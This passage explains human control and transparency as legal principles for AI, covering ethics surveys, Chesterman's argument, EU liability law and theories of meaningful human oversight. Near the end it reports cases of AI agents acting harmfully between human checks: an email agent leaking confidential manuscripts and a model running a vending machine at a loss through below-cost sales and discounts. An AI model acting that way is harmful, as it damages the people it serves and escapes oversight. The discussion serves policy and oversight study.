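# Human control and transparency as legal principles for AI, and how they become general rules

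## From AI ethics principles to law: the background

Human control and transparency are two principles that recur in public statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Human control means that people decide what an AI system may do, can change or stop it, and answer for the result. Transparency means that people can learn that AI is in use, how it works in general, and why it produced a given result. Both first spread through the many ethics documents without legal force that companies, governments and international bodies published between 2016 and 2021. Lawmakers have since begun to write them into law, including the European Union's AI Act of 2024. In *From Ethics to Law*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2023) argues that most of the principles in those documents repeat duties people already have, and that new rules are needed mainly for human control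 and transparency.

### The wave of principles

Attempts to write norms for intelligent machines predate the current boom in AI. Chesterman recounts that a first international symposium on "roboethics" met in Sanremo, Italy, in 2004, that a European research network produced a "Roboethics Roadmap" in 2006, and that a retreat held by two British research councils in 2010 produced a set of principles for robotics. The pace increased from 2016, when the Partnership on AI, an industry association, published its Tenets. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, followed with the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017, and Microsoft, IBM and Google all issued principles in the first half of 2018. Jessica Fjeld, a lawyer at Harvard who later led a survey of these texts, said in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical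 Principles* (2020) that she had felt she was hearing about a new set "every other day".

The texts with the most political weight came a little later, from bodies that represent many states. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) list seven requirements, with "human agency and oversight" first and transparency fourth. An expert group appointed by the Commission presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019, after an open consultation on a first draft drew more than 500 comments. Six weeks later the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted what it calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it that June.

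The five principles in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) include "transparency and explainability" but, unlike the European list, not human control. Human oversight appears as an example of a safeguard under the principle on the rule of law and human rights. In 2024, the OECD added to its safety principle that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

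Individual governments also wrote their own texts, including Singapore, Australia and China in 2019 and New Zealand in 2020. The Pope endorsed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The text with the broadest membership was UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the organisation's 193 member states adopted in November 2021.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. They tagged the passages that expressed an ethical value and grouped the tags under eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm and responsibility (60 each), and privacy (47).

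Human control had no heading of its own in this survey. The nearest was "freedom and autonomy", which covered words such as consent, choice and self-determination, and which 34 documents mentioned. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Fjeld and co-authors, compared 36 prominent documents under eight themes, one of which was "human control of technology". That theme appeared in 69 per cent of the documents, compared with 94 per cent for transparency and explainability and 100 per cent for fairness and non-discrimination. The measured support for human control therefore depends a good deal on how the researchers defined their categories, though in both surveys it is much lower than support for transparency.

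Counting mentions also hides disagreement about meaning. Jobin and colleagues found that documents which agreed on transparency differed over what developers should disclose: source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, who is responsible for it, or investments in AI. They differed over method as well. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions were suggested mostly by private companies.

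The consensus was also not worldwide. Issuers in the United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country was represented except through international bodies. The researchers read texts in five European languages and stopped collecting in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its AI principles. Companies wrote 19 of the documents, more than any other group, and Jobin and colleagues note the suspicion that some of them hoped to avoid regulation altogether by writing principles. The number of documents kept growing, and the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a public list compiled by the German research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, reached 167 entries.

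### Six recurring themes

Chesterman (2021), in *The Robot Century*, boiled the documents down to six themes, and he kept the same list in his longer treatment two years later:

1. Human control: AI should add to what people can do rather than reduce it, and should stay under their control.
2. Transparency: people should be able to understand AI systems and to obtain explanations of their decisions.
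3. Safety: AI systems should perform as their makers intend and should resist hacking.
4. Accountability: a remedy should be available when AI causes harm.
5. Non-discrimination: AI systems should be inclusive and fair, and free of impermissible bias.
6. Privacy: those who build and use AI should protect the data that it runs on, personal data above all.

Other ideas in the documents are either covered by these or fall outside them. Chesterman sees calls for AI to be "beneficent", or to promote human values, as calls for ethics in general or for human control in particular. Demands that AI be sustainable, or that its benefits reach everyone, concern how people deploy the technology more than what it should be able to do.

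Chesterman writes that virtually all the documents since 2018 include some version of the six principles. Fjeld's figure for human control is lower, at 69 per cent, but her sample goes back to 2016, and the figure also depends on whether one counts text such as the OECD's subordinate clause on oversight or only headings. More importantly, Chesterman observes that none of the six seems controversial and that the drafters put comparatively little effort into working out what they mean in practice. Some drafters openly defended this, arguing that a text has to cover technologies and problems nobody has yet foreseen, but such a text may be too vague to guide anyone in a specific case.

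### Principles, rules and two kinds of standard

Lawyers distinguish principles from rules, and traffic law shows the difference. A principle, such as "drive safely", is a general aim that guides decisions without settling what a driver must do at a particular bend. A rule, such as "drive no faster than 50 km/h", fixes in advance what the law requires or forbids. The driver can check compliance with a speedometer and the police can check it with a radar gun, and neither has to judge what speed is safe.

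A legislature can also put something close to the principle into the traffic code, for instance a duty to drive at a speed that is reasonable in the conditions. This is a legal standard. It carries a penalty, unlike a slogan on a billboard, but its content stays open until a court or an official applies it to the rain, the traffic and the width of the road on the day. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of the choice between the two, distinguishes them by timing: a rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards. A rule gives certainty in advance but never fits its purpose exactly. Under the 50 km/h limit, a driver doing 55 on an empty, dry road at dawn breaks the law, while one doing 50 in thick fog outside a school complies with the limit.

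A technical standard, unlike a legal standard, is a specification that a standards body writes, mostly for engineers. For example, it might set how far a speedometer reading may differ from the true speed and how a laboratory should measure the error. It does not determine how fast anyone should drive, but a speed limit would be hard to obey or enforce without something like it. Technical standards are not binding by themselves, but a law can use one to define compliance, which gives an engineering committee's choices legal weight. The word "standard" can be confusing because legal standards are among the vaguest norms, while technical standards are often the most exact. The OECD and UNESCO also use the word for their recommendations, which are neither legal standards in this sense nor technical standards.

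The same aim for AI can take any of these forms. "People should remain in control of delivery robots" is a principle. A duty to keep the robots under "effective oversight" is a legal standard, and a requirement that every robot carry a red stop button is a rule. A technical standard would specify the force needed to press the button and the distance within which the robot must then stop.

Whether a norm is binding does not depend on how precise it is. "Soft law" is the usual term for norms that no court will enforce but that their authors expect people to follow. For example, an insurer's leaflet advising drivers to keep to 40 km/h near schools is precise but not binding, while the duty to drive at a reasonable speed is binding but vague. Nearly all the AI principles of 2016 to 2021 were soft law, and most were also vague. The OECD describes its recommendations as "not legally binding", though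 they carry a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best. UNESCO recommends that its member states apply the text "on a voluntary basis".

A company's principles are weaker still, since the company can rewrite them. In 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, pledged that the firm would not design or deploy AI for weapons meant to hurt people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Employees had objected to Google's part in a Pentagon project on using AI to help weapons systems identify targets, and the company withdrew from it. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google published revised principles in February 2025 that omitted both promises.

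Soft law can lead to binding law. Chesterman treats the European expert group's guidelines as the precursor of the draft AI Act that followed in 2021. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature the first international treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike a recommendation, a treaty binds the states that join it.

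The most famous "laws" for intelligent machines are the three that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots in a 1942 story. Robots must not harm people or stand by while people come to harm; they must obey human orders, unless this breaks the first law; and they must protect themselves, unless this breaks either of the others. These are not law in any of the senses above. Fictional engineers build them into the robots' brains to limit what a robot can do, whereas legal rules tell people and organisations what they ought to do, and a state enforces them against those who disobey. A speed limit, for example, is a legal rule that binds the driver, while an engine that cuts out at 50 km/h only limits what the car can do. Chesterman's *When to Regulate AI* also reports the criticism that Asimov's laws put obligations on the technology instead of on the people who create it. The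 laws fail even in the story that introduced them, where a conflict between the second and third paralyses a robot until a man puts himself in danger to trigger the first. Even so, according to press reports in 2007, South Korea was considering them as the basis for a charter of robot ethics.

### Learning systems, agents and the people around them

Such rules are hard to write for AI partly because of how the systems work. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. In conventional software, a programmer could write the 50 km/h limit into a car as a single line, which an inspector could find and read. Many AI systems learn from data instead. Developers give the system many examples, such as recordings of people driving, and a training procedure adjusts the system's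 internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs match the examples well enough. The resulting car may keep to 50 km/h in town even though no line of its code sets that limit. Its makers can test how it behaves, but they cannot simply look up why it slowed down at one crossing and not at the next. Some systems also keep changing after release, which the OECD took into account when it revised its definition in 2023.

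An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. A navigation app recommends a turn and leaves the driving to a person. An agent told to get someone to a meeting in another city might compare trains, book and pay for a seat, email the host about a delay, and rebook if the train doesn't come. The person may see only the instruction and the outcome, with dozens of actions in between that nobody individually approved.

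Responsibility for any of these systems usually falls to more than one organisation. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants and a hospital uses it to hire nurses, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The firm knows how it trained the program, but the hospital's staff know who applied and can overrule the ranking.

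They may not, because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Drivers show it when they follow a navigation app past a "road closed" sign, or miss a hazard because the car's warning system stayed silent. Chesterman raises the problem in connection with weapons. If a machine scans the terrain, picks out a target and proposes the angle and mode of attack, and a soldier then has to approve the shot, the machine's proposal has become the default. Automation bias makes the soldier significantly more likely to accept it, so the human decision may be, in Chesterman's word, "artificial".

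## Why human control and transparency are singled out

Writing a principle into a new statute adds little if the principle only tells people to obey a law that already binds them. Chesterman uses this test to ask which of the six principles are necessary at all. His answer has four steps.

### The argument step by step

1. Accountability, non-discrimination and privacy mostly ask the makers and users of AI to comply with laws that most countries already have. A bank may not refuse a loan because of the applicant's race, whether a clerk or a program makes the decision.
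2. Safety is largely a matter of product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm their defective products cause. Chesterman adds a duty to take reasonable precautions against hacking.
3. Human control and transparency could restrict the development of AI beyond what existing law does. Product liability, for example, does not stop a company from selling a system that nobody can explain, so long as it harms no one.
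4. Lawmakers therefore need some new rules of general application, meaning rules that cut across industries, primarily to secure these two principles.

The word "primarily" leaves room for exceptions. Chesterman also expects compulsory insurance for some AI systems and laws against abusing lifelike robots, comparable to animal cruelty laws.

The third step supports the conclusion only if there are also reasons to want the extra restrictions. A rule can go beyond existing law without being needed, as a ban on blue robots would. Chesterman gives different reasons for each principle.

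### The reasons for each principle

Chesterman gives a moral and a political reason for human control. The moral reason concerns grave choices, above all killing in war. He would forbid AI to make that choice because he thinks morality requires a human to take responsibility for it. He holds this view while accepting that autonomous weapons may one day obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. His earlier article *The Problem of Autonomy* (2020) notes that many war crimes result from fatigue, fear or anger, which machines do not have.

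The political reason, Chesterman argues, is that public decisions affecting people's rights and obligations should stay with office-holders who can be held accountable for them, even if an AI system would make better decisions than politicians and judges. A minister who closes a hospital, for example, has to defend the closure in parliament and may lose her seat over it. In his view, the legitimacy of a decision depends more on this accountability than on whether the decision is correct.

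Neither reason gets weaker as the technology improves. An argument from safety would, because the case for keeping a person involved weakens whenever a system's error rate falls. Chesterman leaves most private uses of AI, such as transport and medical devices, to that kind of weighing of drawbacks and benefits, but excludes lethal force and public authority from it. Anyone who accepts his reasons must also accept some worse outcomes, perhaps more wrongly decided welfare claims, so that a person remains answerable. Someone who judges institutions purely by their results will not want to accept those outcomes, and better data on error rates won't settle the disagreement.

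The case for transparency is more practical. Outsiders who cannot find out how a decision was made cannot tell whether a bank discriminated, a manufacturer was careless, or an official considered the right facts. Chesterman calls transparency a necessary precursor to effective regulation, but acknowledges that it costs money and does not solve every problem.

This is a problem for the first two steps of his argument. If victims and regulators need new transparency rules before they can use the laws against discrimination or unsafe products, those laws were not sufficient as they stood.

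### How far existing law covers the other four

Courts have often applied existing law without needing special rules for AI. In 2019 the Singapore International Commercial Court heard a dispute between two firms, Quoine and B2C2, whose programs had traded cryptocurrency with each other. A defect in Quoine's software led it to make seven trades, worth about $12 million, at 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed them and pleaded mistake, which can undo a contract if the other side knew of the error. As *The Problem of Autonomy* recounts, the judge found that the programs could not know anything, so he asked what the programmer of B2C2's software had known when he wrote it. The programmer could not have foreseen Quoine's later mistake, and Quoine was liable.

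Driverless cars have needed new legislation because most traffic offences are aimed at a human driver. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator, Georgia treats the person who causes the car to move as the operator, and Tennessee counts the driving system itself as the driver. Because these new rules are specific to cars, they fit Chesterman's view that regulating AI is mostly a matter of adapting existing law one sector at a time.

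A more serious objection is that liability comes late. Chesterman himself quotes a committee of the British House of Commons, which warned that courts apply legal principles only "when something untoward has already happened". He adds that judge-made law depends on which disputes happen to reach a court. Many countries do require safety checks before products such as medical devices go on sale, and liability itself gives manufacturers a reason to prevent injuries they expect to pay for. But that incentive works only if injured people can win their cases.

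Suppose a learning algorithm controls a patient's insulin pump and the pump delivers an overdose. To win a claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, the patient must prove her injury, a defect in the pump, and the causal link between them. The injury is easy to show, but to prove the defect and the causal link she needs software and test records that the manufacturer holds, and an expert who can explain why the algorithm chose that dose. When EU lawmakers revised the directive, they acknowledged that injured people have trouble gathering evidence, especially as products become technically more complex (Council of the European Union, 2024).

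The revised law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), keeps the old principle that manufacturers are liable regardless of fault. It extends that principle to AI and other software, including, as Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out, software sold on its own. It also makes proof easier in several ways:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
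- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements or malfunctions obviously in ordinary use.
- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
- If technical complexity still leaves the claimant facing "excessive difficulties", the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* calls this the most significant change. The claimant then has to show only that the point is likely.

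The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. DataGuidance points to a recital in the directive's explanatory preamble, which says that a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show excessive difficulty. This would directly benefit the patient with the insulin pump.

None of this has been tested in practice yet. The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third of member states had published draft bills. According to the National Law Review, products marketed before the December 2026 deadline stay under the 1985 directive, so the old burden of proof will apply to many AI systems for years.

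The revision partly supports Chesterman's argument. To deal with unsafe AI, the EU amended a law that also covers products such as toasters and ladders, which is largely what his argument would lead us to expect. But the law did need amending, and several of the most important changes were made because claimants cannot see how the product works.

The directive also covers only death, injury (including psychological harm), property damage, and lost or corrupted data. Under its recitals, discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves give rise to a claim. In September 2022, the European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims of that sort. For fault-based claims, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault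 had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People who suffer harms the directive does not cover must rely on national liability rules and on equality and data protection law.

Discrimination by an AI system can be hard to detect without access to the system. Amazon built a program to screen job applicants, trained it on ten years of past applications, and shut it down after its own programmers found that it had learned to mark women down. A rejected applicant could hardly have learned of this bias from her rejection letter. *The Problem of Autonomy* adds that an algorithm's apparent objectivity can in effect reverse the burden of proof, since the person affected has to argue against a result that looks neutral.

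European equality law had dealt with opaque decisions long before this. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish equal pay case, the EU's Court of Justice considered a pay system that employees could not understand. It held that if women could show that their average pay was lower than men's across a fairly large group, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the court ruled that a rejected job applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired instead, but that a judge may count the employer's silence against it. Both rulings support Chesterman's position, because they show existing law adjusting to opacity without a principle made for AI. But they help only people who already suspect discrimination. In *We, the Robots?* (2021), Chesterman concedes that explanations given after an adverse decision depend on people knowing that they have been harmed,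 and that they will not always know. He would add audits, an ombudsperson for AI, and impact assessments before a system goes into use.

In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a review essay on the power of technology companies, Chesterman writes that governments applying existing law to these companies, particularly antitrust and intellectual property law, have been "hopelessly outgunned" by corporate lawyers. This is in some tension with his earlier confidence in existing law, but it does not refute his argument, because the same government lawyers would have to enforce any new rule on human control or transparency. It suggests that enforcement may matter more than the list of principles.

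Roger Brownsword (2022), a legal scholar at King's College London, had raised a related doubt in a review of *We, the Robots?*. He wondered why Chesterman has to work so hard to show that existing law is in good shape. He suggested that people may not notice that they already know how to regulate a given technology. For systems spread across borders, however, he feared that people may be well aware that they don't know how. Brownsword reads the book as saying that what is mainly lacking is institutions, and Chesterman does propose an international AI agency to enforce global red lines.

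### How new the two principles are

One objection to the claim that human control and transparency go beyond existing law is that they, too, are old law. Legal systems have long limited how far officials may delegate their discretion, and courts and public bodies have long had to give reasons for many of their decisions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for instance, requires the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions.

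Chesterman stresses this continuity. *The Problem of Autonomy* models human control on the regulation of mercenaries. A 1989 treaty tried to ban mercenaries, but it defined them partly by the desire for private gain, which is hard to prove, and few states signed. The Montreux Document, which government experts drew up in 2008 with the Swiss government and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), concentrated on the states that hire private forces. It says that a state keeps its legal obligations when it uses contractors, and that it may not outsource some activities at all. Chesterman infers that certain functions are "inherently governmental" and that a state may not transfer them to contractors, machines or anyone else. On this account, the limit on handing public power to AI extends an existing rule on outsourcing.

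Even Chesterman's clearest example of a new red line may already be law. The ICRC said in 2018 that a weapon system beyond human control would be unlawful "by its very nature". Some opponents of such weapons rely on general humanitarian principles, but Chesterman does not conclude from those principles that the weapons are already unlawful. States disagree about whether a new treaty is needed.

Many of the old rules, however, required a human only because their drafters could not imagine anything else, and such a requirement gives little protection once it becomes inconvenient. The British Taxes Management Act, for example, provided for "an officer of the Board" to issue certain notices to taxpayers. Taxpayers facing penalties objected that a computer had produced their notices, and in 2020 Parliament passed a provision allowing the tax authority to use computers for such work.

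Old limits on delegation also rely on the delegate being able to answer questions. A court can summon a private contractor, ask why he acted and punish him, but it can do none of this to a program. Outside government, the duty to give reasons applies unevenly, and employers and landlords in many countries may turn people away without explaining why. The old rules also govern particular decisions, whereas a human control rule could forbid a company to build certain kinds of system, even if none had yet made a decision or hurt anyone.

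The line between principles that repeat existing law and principles that need new law is therefore less sharp than Chesterman's four steps suggest. Safety needed new legislation, while human control and transparency have long histories in public law. A narrower version of his claim holds up better. Rules based on these two principles can make a system or decision process unlawful even when it works well and nobody can show any damage, which laws on liability and discrimination seldom do.

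### Rival accounts

In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences, proposes "AI legal neutrality", the principle that the law should not discriminate between human and machine behaviour. In one of his examples, an employer pays payroll taxes on a worker's wages but not on a machine that does the same job, so it may automate even when the person does the job better. Abbott would remove this difference in treatment, whereas a human control rule deliberately creates one.

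Chesterman replies that Abbott soon abandons his own principle. Abbott does not want legal personality for AI systems and, on Chesterman's reading, does not want to judge people by the standards of machines either. That leaves examining each area of law in turn, which Chesterman finds sensible but insufficient without some general rules. He repeated this reply and the rest of the argument almost word for word in *Why, When, and How to Regulate AI* (2025). That article still describes the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, as a draft, so it shows that he stood by his position but not that he reconsidered it in light of the Act.

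One part of the reply is doubtful, because Abbott did argue in an earlier article, *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), that once machines become safer than people, courts should judge human conduct against what a machine would have done. The deeper disagreement is about whether equal performance justifies equal treatment. It probably does for a parking assistant, and neutrality is a good guide there. Chesterman's reasons for human control imply that equal performance does not justify equal treatment for judges and soldiers, since a program that reaches the same verdict as a judge still cannot be held accountable for it.

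Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, objected that Asimov's laws put obligations on robots instead of on the people behind them. His *Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017) puts duties on those who use algorithms. They should act as information fiduciaries towards their customers, with the kind of loyalty and care that a doctor owes a patient. They also have duties to the wider public, mainly not to make others bear the harm from their decisions, which Balkin compares to pollution. For example, a lender's scoring system may slightly damage the prospects of thousands of people, without any intent to discriminate and without a defect that a court could identify.

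Balkin's idea of diffuse harm as pollution challenges the claim that accountability only requires compliance with existing law. If he is right, lawmakers also need to create new duties for these harms, because current rules do not prohibit many of them. Chesterman agrees with Balkin about who should bear the duties. He links human control to accountability by saying that people and companies remain answerable for what they do through a machine. But he does not discuss harm as pollution, and his list of new rules has no obvious place for it.

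Frank Pasquale proposed a fourth law to add to Balkin's three, then wrote four of his own in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020). Under these, AI should complement professionals, not replace them. It should not counterfeit humanity. It should not intensify arms races in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It should always indicate who created, controls and owns it.

Two of these are close to Chesterman's idea of transparency, since he also wants minimum rules to ensure that people can identify AI systems and trace harm to an owner, operator or manufacturer. The first goes much further than his version of human control. Chesterman reserves certain decisions for people, mainly those about lethal force and public authority. Pasquale would protect the role of teachers, doctors and other professionals across the economy, because he thinks their judgment is part of what makes the service good.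 Pasquale's position depends on a view about the value of work as well as about responsibility, and it would rule out many uses that Chesterman would leave to ordinary liability law.

The remaining objection is that transparency is only a means and should not rank equally with human control. Chesterman largely agrees, and says that transparency is not an ethical principle as such. Brownsword notes that disclosure can help people game a system, and quotes Chesterman's admission that transparency will not prevent "inferior, impermissible, or illegitimate decisions". For example, a company could publish every detail of an unfair scoring formula and keep using it.

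Still, a means can deserve a general rule if enough other laws depend on it. Company law requires firms to keep accounts even when nobody suspects fraud, because tax inspectors, lenders and shareholders all need them and cannot reconstruct them afterwards. Records of how an AI system reached its decisions serve a similar range of users. But these users need different information. A rejected applicant wants to know why she was turned down, while a safety regulator wants the test results. A company with only a general duty to be "transparent" would not know what to record or whom to show it to.

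## What human control means

A law that orders companies to keep AI "under human control" would be unclear, because it does not specify what people have to control. Suppose a hospital uses a program to rank patients waiting for surgery. A surgeon can control a single decision by changing one patient's place in the ranking. A manager can control the running system by checking the rankings every week and switching the program off if they go wrong. The hospital's board can control whether to use such a program at all. None of these powers includes the others. The surgeon may be able to correct every ranking she sees and still have no say in whether the hospital keeps the program, and the board may never look at a single case.

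### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines have a term that roughly fits each of these powers. Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a law firm's summary, gives the definitions:

- With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. She controls single decisions.
- With a human on the loop, a person can take part in the design and monitors the system once it is in use. She controls the running system.
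- With a human in command, a person oversees the system as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides whether to use it.

According to the guidelines, keeping a person in the loop is often impossible and not always desirable. The phrase has still become a popular assurance, which Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) consider mostly empty in *Humanwashing*. The loop comes from robotics, where sensors feed a controller, the controller moves the machine, and the sensors register the result. Engineers can add a human supervisor to this loop. A program that scores loan applications has no such loop, since it takes in information from many places and produces a decision. Saying that someone is "in the loop" of that program does not specify what she sees, when she can step in, or whether stepping in changes anything. Companies also have a legal reason to like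 the phrase, because some protections in EU data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) keeps the vocabulary but defines it causally, by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision results, the person is in the loop, which the paper compares to being a gate. If the decision takes effect anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, they are on the loop, which it compares to being a switch. In the hospital, the surgeon is in the loop if a ranking takes effect only when she signs it, and on the loop if it takes effect at six o'clock unless she objects. The Commission's definition arguably puts her in the loop in both cases, because she can intervene in every decision. Yet if she is ill that evening, the ranking that needs her signature waits, while the other takes effect without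 her.

A person on the loop can step in before a decision takes effect, or review a batch of decisions afterwards and change how the system handles later cases. She can also set limits before the system runs and revise them based on the results, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. In their example, a self-driving car changes lanes only when the driver confirms, and picks its own route unless she overrides it. In an emergency it brakes faster than she could react, but she still has some control over the braking if she can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

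Baum and Laux argue that a person who can intervene in an automated system can protect people better than one who must approve each decision. EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which many lawyers read as requiring a person in the decision chain. A clerk who approves every output without looking meets that requirement, at least on the wording, but protects nobody. The AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively. Baum and Laux take this to mean a person who has prepared for the task, watches the system and can step in. Such a person may catch errors that the clerk would approve.

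Baum and Laux's argument is conceptual, with no measurements behind it, and it compares a badly run gate with a well-run switch. A careful gatekeeper would do better than an inattentive supervisor. Even without a diligent gatekeeper, a gate ensures that nothing happens until somebody acts. This is valuable wherever a wrong decision does more harm than a late one, as with an order to demolish a house. Baum and Laux also concede that people find it hard to stay alert to a process they take no part in. The distinction does establish that a legislature can require a human step in every decision without requiring any oversight.

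The person who oversees an AI system is often also the person who uses it. A radiologist who signs reports drafted by an AI system is well placed to notice when it fails, but she also relies on it to finish her work, and over time she may start to read scans the way it does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends spreading oversight over at least three layers. The radiologist corrects individual reports, a system designer looks for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order the developers to retrain the system.

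### Control that is more than presence

Diplomats and campaigners who debated autonomous weapons needed a name for control that amounts to more than presence, and they settled on "meaningful human control". Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for a UN meeting, derive it from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. And a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, has no control in any substantive sense. The word "meaningful" is a placeholder, they write, which signals that states still have to agree on how much control is enough. They propose four elements, none of which is specific to weapons:

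- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome she wants, the technology and the setting;
- timely human action, and the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

"Timely" may mean within days, or within a fraction of a second, when only another machine can intervene. Roff and Moyes want these elements in place before, during and after use, and they accept that how much of each is enough is a political choice.

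In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing, from theories of when people are responsible for what they do.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so its behaviour must change when they change. A system can produce acceptable results without meeting this condition. For example, an image classifier reliably told wolves from huskies, but it had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would therefore have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a lending program might for years refuse people who can't afford a loan, but do so because of the streets they live in, and then also refuse their neighbours who can afford one.

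Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one person who designs or uses the system and understands both what it can do and why others may hold her accountable for its effects. The idea is modelled on the drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because she chose to drink. A person can therefore have control without being nearby or acting at the last moment, and she may be a designer rather than the operator.

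These conditions leave a lot open. The relevant reasons may be those of operators, designers or lawmakers, and people with different values will disagree about which of them count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and serve a bad purpose. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the concept remains vague and contested in law. A legislator or inspector needs something easier to check, and most of what these accounts require of the person comes down to five items:

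1. Information: she knows what the system is for, what it is doing and in what circumstances.
2. Time: she can act before the harm occurs, or at least before it spreads.
3. Competence: she understands what the system can and cannot do, and she can judge the case in front of her.
4. Authority: she can change or stop the outcome, in practice as well as on paper.
5. Answerability: she, or someone else whom an outsider can identify, has to account for the result.

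The list covers only the person, not the machine. A supervisor who has all five items on it may still fail to control a system like the wolf detector, because its good record gives her no reason to step in.

### A loan officer and a plant operator

Suppose a loan officer approves every score that a program gives her. The bank needs her signature to grant or refuse a loan, so she has formal authority over the decision. But she sees only the score, not the applicant's accounts, and has ninety seconds for each case. Because she lacks the information and time to apply her competence as a banker, the people who built the model and set the cut-off score control the decision.

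Her unbroken record of approvals does not prove this by itself, since a careful officer would also have approved every score if they were all sound. Similarly, Baum and Laux say that supervisors who watch a system and never intervene still matter if they would have stopped a defective output. The bank therefore needs to know what the officer does with a wrong score, and it could find out by slipping a few files with known errors into her queue. Counting how often she overrules the program would be a poor test, because she could raise that number by overturning sound decisions.

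An operator who can stop a system but cannot interpret it may intervene wrongly, as happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full while the reactor was losing water. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps that the automatic system had started. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

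These operators could override the machine, and doing so made the accident worse. Of the items on the checklist, they mainly lacked information, and without it their other powers were of little use. A stop button gives a person control only if she can tell when to press it and what will happen next. Stopping can also cause harm, for example when the system is a ventilator.

### AI agents between human checks

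An AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at what it has done. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. She loses the time she hoped to save if she approves every reply, but if she only reads a summary at the end of the week, she learns about any harm after it has happened.

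Checking each step might not help her anyway, because every step can look right. The agent declines one meeting because the slot is full and another because the topic seems minor, and by Friday most of the people it has turned away are her own students, who tend to ask at short notice. It sends an unpublished manuscript to a colleague with a good reason to read it, then does the same for several others, and confidential work is soon circulating widely. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that an action may not contain the information a person needs to judge it.

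*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked what the staff wanted, but it lost money over the month because it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A supervisor reviewing each sale separately might still have approved many of them.

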